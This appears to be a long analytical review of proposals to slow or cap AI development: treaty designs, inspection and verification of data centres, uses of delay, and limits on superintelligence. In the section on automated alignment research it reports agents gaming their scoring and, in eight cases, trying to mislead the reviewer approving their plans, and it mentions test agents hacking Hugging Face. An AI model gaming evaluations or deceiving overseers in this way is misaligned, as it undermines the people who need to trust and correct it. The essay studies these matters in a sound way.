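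Companies would then resume training and would have to publish their AI research, but not their models' weights. Publication lets outside scientists examine a new method and warn regulators about it. It also removes much of the reward for inventing a better method, because competitors can copy it immediately. The AI Futures Project wants to weaken this incentive because governments can reverse progress that comes from using more chips by switching chips off, but they can't undo the discovery of a better method.

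One reader doubted that publication would discourage research enough, since the first company to use a method still gains something. Another reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, had accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown in research would have to come from regulation. Another worry was that people could use newly published methods to make dangerous systems from models whose weights are already public. MIRI's 10²³ limit is meant to address this problem.

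From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train more capable systems under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time, and people everywhere can use the results. The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems spend the rest of the decade working on alignment in secure data centres, monitored closely enough to contain them even if they are misaligned. Around 2040, once people are confident that the systems are fully aligned, governments give them control over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". For example, an aligned AI would control the nuclear weapons and refuse to launch them for somebody attempting a coup. People would continue to run everyday policy. Development of superintelligence starts soon after this handover.

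Axios' *First look* (2026) says the message is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Most of Plan A buys time in this sense, and the lasting arrangement comes only at the end. That arrangement also depends on alignment, because the AI systems that guard the nuclear weapons have to be trustworthy. The order is the same as in the old pivotal act plan, but governments agree to it beforehand instead of a single laboratory imposing it.

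Besides delay, Plan A aims to avoid a single winner, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Open research would allow many companies in several countries to stay near the frontier, and governments would agree on rules without merging their projects. The plan also tries to keep progress reversible through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the other's AI data centres but would lose its own in return. This threat is supposed to stop either country from openly racing ahead.

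### Between agreeing and inspecting

Both designs need inspections to start quickly, but arms control treaties often take effect slowly. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, used a database of 128 agreements to study the gap between signing a treaty and ratifying it, the domestic approval that makes it binding. Thirty-three states have signed the Arms Trade Treaty but not ratified it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this delay because its negotiators made it a political agreement that didn't need the US Senate's approval. That also let a later president withdraw in 2018 without asking the Senate.

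A slow start to an AI agreement would waste time and also give countries a chance to evade it. The 120-day period in MIRI's draft treaty begins when the treaty enters into force, so a country that expected to ratify in two years would have two years to hide chips. In Plan A, governments first improvise a crude temporary deal and later replace it with a proper one. This shortens the delay, but the temporary deal has a weak legal basis.

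Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet, and propose starting with measures that build confidence and transparency. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, similarly recommended that the US government use its existing AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

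### What an inspector would see

Verifying either agreement means checking that declared data centres do only what their operators say, and looking for data centres that nobody has declared.

The simplest way to check a declared data centre is to count its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes international inspectors who count the chips and install security cameras so that nobody can take any away unnoticed. Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. A more advanced option is a mechanism on the chip that proves its location remotely, so that inspectors can visit less often.

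Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are doing. A halt would still allow inference, which means running a finished AI system to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training a large system needs chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables between the chips. The chips could then serve customers but couldn't easily train a new frontier system. Inspectors would also monitor electricity use, heat and network traffic for signs of training.

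Inspectors could also make the operator declare every job, then rerun some of them to see whether the results match. Suppose an operator disguises a prohibited training run as 300 ordinary jobs and the inspectors rerun a random 1% of all jobs. They would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of rerunning at least one of the 300 and catching the operator, as long as a false declaration always produces a mismatch and the operator can't run jobs without declaring them. The measurements of electricity and network traffic are meant to catch undeclared jobs.

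Some things would stay hidden. In MIRI's draft, inspectors who review a medium-sized training run can see its code and data under supervision, but can't remove storage devices. Military or other sensitive sites could use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreigners. Monitoring couldn't detect what researchers are thinking about, and clusters below the 16-chip limit wouldn't be on the register.

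The designs address Carlsmith's worry that inspectors would learn a rival's most valuable secrets in different ways. Plan A would make most of those secrets public, leaving mainly the weights to protect. MIRI's draft allows only approved methods in the runs that inspectors review, so there should be fewer secrets worth stealing. Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

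Monitoring inference is much harder than checking that nobody is training a model. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that running existing systems didn't obviously seem enough to speed up progress towards superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that this would change if governments waited. By November 2026, Amodei wanted a temporary ban on companies using their latest models to train the next ones, which suggests that the change has already happened. Inspectors might therefore now have to look at what people ask AI systems to do.

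Plan A allows that kind of monitoring, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, presents it as alarming. The post says that governments would have physical access to readable copies of nearly everything that passes through AI systems, when most business and politics in the scenario would rely on those systems. Private use would be possible, because companies could promise not to keep some customers' data. But Plan A would limit the strictest version of that promise to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without it. Plan A would also ban new advanced models with public weights, so people couldn't avoid the monitoring by running one themselves.

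Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under the likely alternatives, in which fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how it works. He added that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on public weights and with much more private use. This large concession suggests that the surveillance is less essential than it appears in the scenario. The critic would presumably reply that governments choose which version to adopt. The scenario has elaborate arrangements to stop countries from leaving the deal, but the critic found nothing comparable to stop them from dropping the privacy rules.

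### Who decides disputed cases

Even if every government could see what the others were doing, they would disagree about what to allow. The same critic's main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disagreements. In one dispute in the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let AI systems learn new skills while they work. The method could be very lucrative, but regulators at that point judge a system's safety by studying it before release, and this system would keep changing afterwards. Chinese regulators approve the research and American regulators want a ban. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. In general, countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with their votes "weighted by bargaining clout".

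The critic says that agreements exist to replace this kind of contest with rules, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes is supposed to. Without rules, governments would have few options between arguing by telephone and destroying each other's data centres. Nuclear deterrence has a clear signal because radar can detect missiles, whereas experts would disagree about whether there was an AI emergency. A government might also threaten an attack for other reasons, for instance if its economy depended less on AI than its rival's.

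Kokotajlo answered that his team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen correctly. He said they would gladly adopt a better international structure if somebody proposed one, and that even without one, open research and mutual threats would improve on the present. This is a fair defence against the claim that Plan A would be worse than a race, but it doesn't help much with the critic's main point, which was whether states would sign. The critic also suspects that the gap isn't an oversight, because any tiebreaker acceptable to Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing.

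Under MIRI's draft, an executive council, initially just the United States and China, decides by consensus, and each member can veto what the technical body does. If the two disagree, the existing limits stay. This rule suits a halt, where refusing permission is usually the safe choice, better than it suits Plan A, where the limits have to keep rising. Under Plan A, a deadlock could leave AI too weak to do the alignment research the plan depends on.

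The veto also causes problems for MIRI's proposal. As training methods improve, a limit that was safe becomes too loose. The head of the technical body can tighten it immediately in an emergency, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. A government that preferred the looser limit could withhold its approval until the change expired. Each government could also refuse to approve the other's medium-sized training runs for reasons unrelated to safety, to gain bargaining power.

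A better procedure wouldn't settle which country ends up ahead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The two governments would have to agree on terms before inspectors could check whether each side was complying.

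### When officials ignore the alarm

Monitoring can show that a project is dangerous without making anybody stop it. The AI Futures Project's own list of ways Plan A could fail includes three in which the monitoring works: regulators defer to the companies they supervise, officials underestimate risks because they want their own projects to succeed, or a leader decides to race ahead and dares others to stop him.

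A commenter under the project's announcement imagined a less dramatic failure. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics think its model has become subtly smarter, but standard tests don't show it. They write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about an ocean data centre that is harming fish. By the time the regulator raises the matter with India, other companies have copied the method. Two months later the technique shows signs of making models more likely to scheme against their users, and the president has to find time to persuade other leaders to reverse it. The commenter didn't think regulating research this way could slow progress by more than half.

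The story is invented, but much of it would be familiar to anyone who has dealt with an overworked regulator. Plan A answers that research is public, so scientists and voters in every country can see the problem and put pressure on officials. Mutual threats also give governments a reason to comply. These are stronger answers to deliberate cheating than to neglect. A government that fears losing its data centres has good reason not to train a secret model, but an official who wrongly believes a model is safe doesn't think there is anything to fear.

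MIRI's draft is less exposed to this because a training run above 10²² operations can't start until both sets of inspectors approve it, so inaction by officials delays the run. Overworked inspectors might still approve runs without checking them properly, and the approval rule wouldn't prevent a researcher from making a discovery in secret.

### Plan S

Some of Plan A's critics would rather stop AI development than manage it, and the scenario includes their alternative as "Plan S". According to the podcast transcript *AI 2040 Plan S*, the plan aims to stop frontier research worldwide by 2030. Existing data centres and AI systems would keep running, with no new training. MIRI's proposal is similar, but it allows smaller training runs and accepts that superintelligence may be built one day.

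A stricter version would dismantle the industry that makes the chips. One commenter proposed destroying many of the existing chips, the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them, and dispersing the teams that know how to build them. If the agreement later collapsed, it might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier systems again, which would leave time to negotiate another agreement. Governments are also better at controlling factories than ideas. Scher and colleagues considered this option and agreed that a country might then need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and because they were optimistic that strong verification would be enough if governments were willing to enforce the rules.

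Kokotajlo said that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but he wasn't sure. His main concern was hidden chips. Under Plan A, rivals would have vast legal data centres, so a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage over them, but it might gain a large one if rivals had destroyed their data centres. The commenter thought that spies would probably discover such a project and that governments would bomb it. He also thought that Plan A would give a cheater more resources, because a secretly trained AI could take over the large data centres and robot factories that the plan allows.

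Another critic preferred Plan S because it denies governments control of powerful AI. He argued that for every plan in which a group of states manages the technology fairly, there is a nearly identical plan in which they keep the power for themselves, and the states would always prefer that one. Kokotajlo replied that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that several governments, some of them democracies, would be much less dangerous than a single dictator. But he agreed that the technology tends to concentrate power, and said that Plan A does about as well as any available plan, "except maybe Plan S".

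## What extra time would be used for, and how much is worth buying

Even if every government honoured a slowdown, it would make nobody safer unless people did something useful with the time. Advocates of a slowdown disagree about what that should be, and their plans need anywhere from a few months to several decades. The plans also need different resources. Research by AI systems takes large data centres, while raising a generation of cleverer humans does not.

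### Alignment research by people and by AI

Most supporters of delay want it for alignment research, but MIRI's leaders doubt that people are capable of it. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 post from the institute, according to which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, believe humanity "should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability".

Carlsmith puts more hope in AI systems that do alignment research themselves. He wants any restraint to leave these systems enough compute and to give researchers access to ones capable enough for the job. An August 2026 experiment gives some evidence of how close such systems are. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known ways in which language models misbehave, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's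 mistaken belief). For each failure, they picked a small open model to repair.

Five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a way to retrain the model, write down the method before seeing any results, and train the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five public tests.

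The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the original model and a perfect result. The program combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that achieved nothing on one test scored zero overall, even if it did very well on two others. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also banned agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and kept one test for each failure hidden.

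The agents' best method beat the original model on the hidden test for all ten failures. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up when an automated auditor probed the models in longer conversations.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers $150 an hour to attempt the same task. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour.

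The team, two of whom are at Anthropic, doesn't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Scores vary by chance, so the highest of 150 probably owes something to luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would overstate its method's quality by about 8 points. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

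Much of this work could continue through a strict halt. Half an hour on one such chip is about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a thousandth of the amount that would need inspectors' approval under MIRI's draft treaty. But the agents were repairing failures that people had already described and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when AI systems work on tasks for days, which would make every experiment on them slow. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. That is a reason to want more time, but the experiment gives little evidence of how well agents would use it.

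In a smaller trial, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This resembles the handoff in Greenblatt's plans. But the agent was optimising for the same audit that measured its success, so the 65% probably overstates how well it aligned the model.

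The agents in the main experiment also cheated, and a monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 attempts. In most, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. The reported results include none of these methods. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring itself.

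### Making people smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares would use a long halt to increase human intelligence, and would leave alignment to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects most versions of this plan to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the methods and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research at the speed of a biological brain. If the method were genetic, the enhanced people would have to grow up first.

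Whole brain emulation, running a working copy of a human brain on a computer, could avoid some of this delay, since copies could run quickly and in large numbers. Carlsmith thinks the technology is still quite far away. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a large increase in effort, or help from AI, could make a big difference. He still expects capable automated researchers to arrive sooner, because brain emulation depends on slow laboratory biology.

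Enhancement also has its own safety problem. The reasons to think an AI with almost any goal might seek power also apply to very intelligent humans, and a small enhanced group could have values that other people don't share. Its members would probably have to experiment on real AI systems eventually, and governments would again need a way to decide which experiments were safe. The plan therefore needs the longest halt, and Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades.

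### Time for institutions

A delay can be worth having even if alignment research makes no progress during it, because societies can use the time to adapt. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that societies should reduce the harm that a given AI capability does once it has spread to a given extent. They sort the measures into ones that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage afterwards. If AI makes it easy to fake a voice, for instance, a bank could stop accepting voices as proof of identity, train its staff to recognise fakes, and refund customers who lose money.

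Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a few leading developers reach a dangerous capability and when almost anybody can have it. She argues that because costs fall so quickly, governments can't keep such capabilities scarce for long and should use the buffer to prepare.

The compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling, which is why MIRI's draft restricts research. The rate of decline gives a rough idea of how long the buffer would last. Carlsmith cites a halving time of about eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14. At that rate, a group with a hundredth of a leading developer's compute could match the leader's current system in about four and a half years, with a range of just under three to nearly eight. That might be enough time to improve email scanners, but not to install air filters in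 every building.

Delaying the first dangerous system gives institutions longer to prepare for it, but doesn't lengthen the time between its arrival and its spread. Measures that slow the spread, such as limits on publishing model weights, do. Institutions also learn by dealing with AI that people are already using, so a halt on training that leaves current systems running would help them more than Buterin's soft pause.

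If Großmann is right that nobody can guarantee alignment, this may be the most dependable use of extra time, but it is also the hardest to finish. Carlsmith warns that proposals to slow down, prepare more and become wiser always sound reasonable in theory, and that the downsides of delay are easy to forget.

### Whether to save the delay for later

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed argument that delay is worth most when AGI is nearly ready. Once AGI exists, researchers can probe the real system under controlled conditions instead of guessing from weaker systems which methods will still apply. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

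In one of his scenarios, the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. A risk that started at 50% would be about 26% after 1.3 years and about 20% after five more. At rates like these, a short pause just before launch reduces risk more than a much longer pause at any other time, and it can even make sense to hurry towards AGI to reach the period of rapid safety gains sooner.

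The rates are Bostrom's assumptions, and nobody has measured them. He has good reasons to expect research to become more productive near the end, but it would also become more dangerous, as when agents taking part in a test hacked Hugging Face. Earlier research may also carry over better than he assumes. The methods in the Anthropic experiment still worked on models several times larger, though the gap to a frontier system is much greater.

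Another argument against pausing early is that it may lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes. If companies stop training frontier systems while chips and training methods keep improving, the first company to resume can skip several intermediate systems. Researchers call this potential for a jump an overhang. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, then after two years one chip could do work that previously took eight.

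The larger the overhang, the less time a pause buys. Suppose a fraction f of normal progress continues out of sight during a pause of D years, and developers put all of it to use as soon as the pause ends. Dangerous systems then arrive (1 − f) × D years later than they otherwise would. If half of normal progress continues, a two-year pause buys one year. If all of it continues, the pause buys no time, and the world has less experience with weaker systems when dangerous ones arrive.

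So a pause needs to slow research as well as training, as MIRI's treaty and Plan A are both meant to do. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause anyway, because fewer people would work on capabilities and they would have less compute for experiments. Developers who had to meet a standard at each new capability level would also use up the overhang in steps. The jump is most likely if the pause collapses, for instance because a new government withdraws.

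People have also used the overhang argument to defend making existing systems as capable as possible now, to avoid surprises later. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls this argument dangerous. Early progress compounds, so a small acceleration today could bring the first lethal AGI forward by much more, and alignment researchers would lose that time.

Politics may also limit how much delay is possible. Some writers on AI risk think the public will tolerate only so much of it, and that advocates should save it for when the danger is close. Bostrom adds that people who see an early pause achieve nothing may refuse a later one that would have helped. Others answer that delaying now may make it easier to delay again. Waiting is also risky, because AI that makes biological weapons easier to build could be widespread by the time a later pause begins. Carlsmith considers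 this a reason to pause earlier, if there is going to be a pause at all.

### When another year pays

Delay has downsides even when it works perfectly. About 60 million people, roughly 0.75% of the world's population, die each year, and a safe superintelligence might cure many of the diseases that kill them. Civilisation also faces threats other than AI during a delay, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts the chance that one of them ends or permanently ruins civilisation at 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century.

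A simple model shows how to weigh these risks against misalignment risk. It is an illustration and can't forecast anything. Let r(t) be the chance that a superintelligence launched in year t is misaligned and destroys everything, and let h be the yearly background risk that a safe one would remove. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − r(t). Waiting a year succeeds if the world gets through the year and the later launch goes well, which has probability (1 − h) × (1 − r(t+1)). Waiting is therefore better if

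r(t) − r(t+1) > h × (1 − r(t+1)).

The left side is the fall in misalignment risk over the year, and the right side is the expected loss from waiting that year. When misalignment risk is near 20%, the loss is about 0.6 percentage points a year at the rate for individuals (0.75% × 0.8) and about 0.08 points at the rate for civilisation (0.1% × 0.8). If a year of research cut the risk from 20% to 19.5%, somebody who cared only about people alive today should launch immediately, while somebody who cared mainly about humanity's long-term survival should wait.

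When the risk is higher, a year of delay doesn't have to reduce it as much to be worthwhile, because a launch that would probably fail is worth less. Greenblatt estimates a 75% risk under his worst plan, and at that level the rate for individuals implies that a year of delay must cut the risk by about 0.19 points. He estimates a 7% risk under his best plan, whose advantages include ten years of lead time. If those extra years accounted for only a tenth of the difference between the two plans, they would still cut the risk by nearly 0.7 points a year, well above the 0.19 needed.

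The same rule shows how long to keep waiting. The table starts with a risk of 20% and assumes that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Its last column uses the higher death rate in Bostrom's paper.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Individuals (0.75%) | Civilisation (0.1%) | Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Launch now | About 70 years | Launch now |
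| 10% | 10 years | 29 years | Launch now |
| 50% | 4 years | 7 years | 3 years |

The choice of background rate makes little difference if safety research is fast, because a wait of a few years is justified under either rate. If research is slow, the justified waits differ by decades. Very long waits would outlast any international agreement that Carlsmith thinks is likely to hold, so under the civilisation rate the practical limit is how long restraint can last.

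The model leaves out the value of the years people live while they wait, so it makes waiting look slightly worse than it is. It also assumes that restraint works, that there is no overhang, and that nobody seizes power in the meantime. The background rate could also change. Carlsmith suspects that the years after a safe superintelligence arrives would still be dangerous, in which case h is smaller and waiting is less harmful. More dangerous pandemics during the delay would make waiting more harmful.

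Binder (2021) used a similar model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The table's slowest row is consistent with this, since the best time to launch at the civilisation rate is when the risk is just under 5%. Binder also noticed that selfish actors who want to survive should accept larger risks than humanity should. Better safety techniques might therefore encourage them to launch earlier, which would cancel some of the benefit.

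### The case for a short delay

Bostrom starts from the fact that 170,000 people die every day. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives the longer expected life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

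When people can choose the date, the best delay depends on the starting risk p, the death rates before and after launch, m₀ and m₁, and the rate k at which risk falls:

t* = (1/k) × ln[p × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months, but if it starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. Both very fast and very slow research favour an early launch, because fast research is soon done and slow research makes waiting pointless. Older, sicker and poorer people should generally want an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable people, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the delay. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly to AGI and then be ready to pause before deploying it widely.

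The eight-month answer depends heavily on the annual death rate, which Bostrom sets at 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high. Using his 0.75% instead, with everything else unchanged, lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. Carlsmith's figure is the share of people who actually die in a year now, so it is the better one for a short delay. Over several decades, though, the death rate of people alive today would climb as they aged, so his figure understates the deaths during a long delay.

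Some other results are just as sensitive to the assumptions. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, an immediate launch is best if the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good, an immediate launch is best again.

Carlsmith objects mainly to counting only people alive now, which he calls "a morally glaring omission". He also doubts that the model describes what those people want. If it did, they should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, but few people live that way, and few are clearly wrong not to. He accepts the structure of the argument, though, and criticises advocates who would hold AI back over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast that risk is falling. He estimates that a well-coordinated world would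 wait at least a few years, and possibly much longer.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Full speed ahead*. He classes *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That seems too strong, since the paper recommends being ready to pause at the most dangerous stage. In what appears to be his reply under the LessWrong version, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the paper's focus on existing people as the right view overall.

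Bostrom's last model is closer to the staged restraint that Carlsmith wants. Decision-makers don't know how dangerous the system is, but they can run tests, and a riskier system fails more often. The best plan is a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and cuts the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

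## Whether limits on superintelligence could be permanent

Bostrom treats delay as a way of choosing when to launch superintelligence, so every delay he recommends is temporary. Supporters of lasting limits think people could go without superintelligence for as long as it stays dangerous, possibly forever, and that if governments could maintain such a limit, nobody would need to solve alignment. They argue convincingly that a limit would be enough, but are less convincing on how it would survive decades of cheaper training methods and changes of government.

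### The next builder

Aligning one superintelligence doesn't stop a careless company from building a misaligned one a year or twenty years later. One essayist who works on extinction risk concludes that aligning a single system hardly reduces the danger. One proposed solution, the "pivotal act", was for the first aligned system to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, but no leading company seems to plan this. That leaves governments to stop careless companies from building dangerous AI, whether or not researchers have solved alignment.

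The essayist adds that rules strong enough to keep advanced AI from almost everybody could also keep it from the leading companies. If governments can enforce such rules permanently, they have removed the risk of an AI takeover without solving alignment. People might still want aligned superintelligence for medicine, wealth or political power, but the companies that stand to profit could pay for that work and prove their systems safe. On this argument, people who want to prevent extinction should put regulation first.

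Supporters of buying time also want rules that bind every developer, but denying AI to almost everyone is easier than denying it to everyone. Once a safe method exists, a company that wants superintelligence can use that method to build it legally, whereas under a total ban it could get superintelligence only by breaking the law. Inspectors would also have aligned systems to help them.

A reader of the essay similarly argued that even one aligned AGI could help detect and stop dangerous ones. The essayist replied that only a state could lawfully stop people from building AI, so the aligned system would become a tool for enforcing regulation, and getting the regulation passed was more urgent. The essayist also expects attackers to have the advantage if aligned systems have to fight off misaligned ones that already exist. If so, one enforcement failure could be fatal even in a world with aligned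 AI, which strengthens the case for strict limits. If defenders have the advantage, solving alignment makes the limits much less necessary. Nobody has seen such a contest, so any prediction about which side would have the advantage is a guess.

### Tool AI

People will put up with a limit for longer if they still get most of what they wanted from the technology. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) builds on that idea by proposing that governments "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence while companies go on building "tool AI". Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology.

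Aguirre defines AGI as a system whose autonomy, generality and intelligence are each at or above the level of the most capable humans. Tool AI lacks at least one of these properties. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at expert level but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts on its own but can do little besides drive. His rules get stricter as a system combines more of the properties.

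| Kind of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in one property | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Strong in two | Register with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | A national authority approves the safety plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, and an off switch nobody can remove |
| Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

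In Aguirre's example, the caps are 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for a running system. He includes the speed cap because a system that runs fast enough, or in enough cooperating copies, could be dangerous without a larger training run. This cap allows one system roughly the output of 100,000 H100s. The training cap is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty, because Aguirre wants it only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that a cap at this level probably wouldn't prevent an AGI capable of disrupting society. For that he relies on licensing and strict liability, which would make developers pay for any harm their AGI did, however careful they had been. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems would face only ordinary law.

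Solving alignment wouldn't automatically lift the limits he proposes. He thinks people could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors, even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted. Altman and Brockman have a similar worry about systems beyond human understanding, but they concluded that limits should evolve, while he wants a prohibition.

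*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, argues that people would lose surprisingly little under limits on superintelligence. Medicine would still advance quickly if biologists and chemists had powerful tools, without a data centre full of artificial geniuses. Cures for all diseases would take longer, which the chapter calls "a real cost", but it argues that almost everyone would still benefit if superintelligence came later, while rushing could lose everything. That is a persuasive argument for a delay of a few years. It gets weaker with every decade of delay, because 60 million people die each year, and it can't justify never building superintelligence, because then nobody would get the benefits.

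Aguirre's limit would stay in place until somebody meets a very high standard. He writes of keeping the gates closed "at least for a while", and under his proposal an international agency could raise the caps if developers could offer something like a mathematical proof of safety.

The boundary around tool AI is also hard to maintain. Aguirre would let companies combine tools into a general and highly capable system if people keep strict control of it, but someone else could combine the same tools without that control. The gates have also opened further since he wrote in March 2025. The agents that hacked Hugging Face carried out long tasks on their own, and Brockman thought that Astra might already count as AGI. Governments that adopted Aguirre's rules today might have to withdraw systems that people use, and he warned that rolling back a deployed system is exceedingly difficult.

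### Two conditions for lifting a ban

The best-known call for a prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 signatures that month, and a 2026 page on its website gives 134,015. The signatories include Hinton and Bengio, and range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

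The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that should not be lifted before scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and controlled, and before there is "strong public buy-in". People who see governance as a way to buy time for alignment are waiting for the first condition, while supporters of durable governance would insist on the second even if researchers solved alignment. Because the statement requires both, the ban would stay in place if the public objected, even after a perfect proof of safety.

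The wording also allows a permanent ban, because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but doesn't require governments to lift it once those conditions are met. It doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or which country's public has to agree. This vagueness probably helped to attract signatories who want different things. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the statement was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry both called superintelligence unnecessary. Russell might stop supporting the ban once there is a good enough safety case, but Harari and Fry's objection would still be a reason to keep it.

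The institute running the campaign published a poll with the statement, in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The poll didn't measure how many people would want to wait for ever. People also answered before anyone had been offered the benefits, and their opinions could change once a rival country has them.

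### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

Most proposals for a lasting limit restrict compute, but a fixed restriction gets weaker every year because developers learn to do more with the same compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better methods have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. If that factor is 3, the two trends together are equivalent to a 15-fold annual increase in compute. A cap on its own would stop the growth in compute but not the improvement in methods, so the annual increase would fall from 15-fold to threefold, and progress that used to take one year would take about two and a half.

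*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with a threefold gain from better methods, this makes a given capability 3.9 times cheaper each year. If both rates held, matching a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,200 in ten years. Aguirre cites a study in which image recognition needed 2.5 times less compute each year, and says a compute limit wouldn't be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved as fast. The agency he proposes could lower the cap to compensate, but each reduction would bring more ordinary computers under its control.

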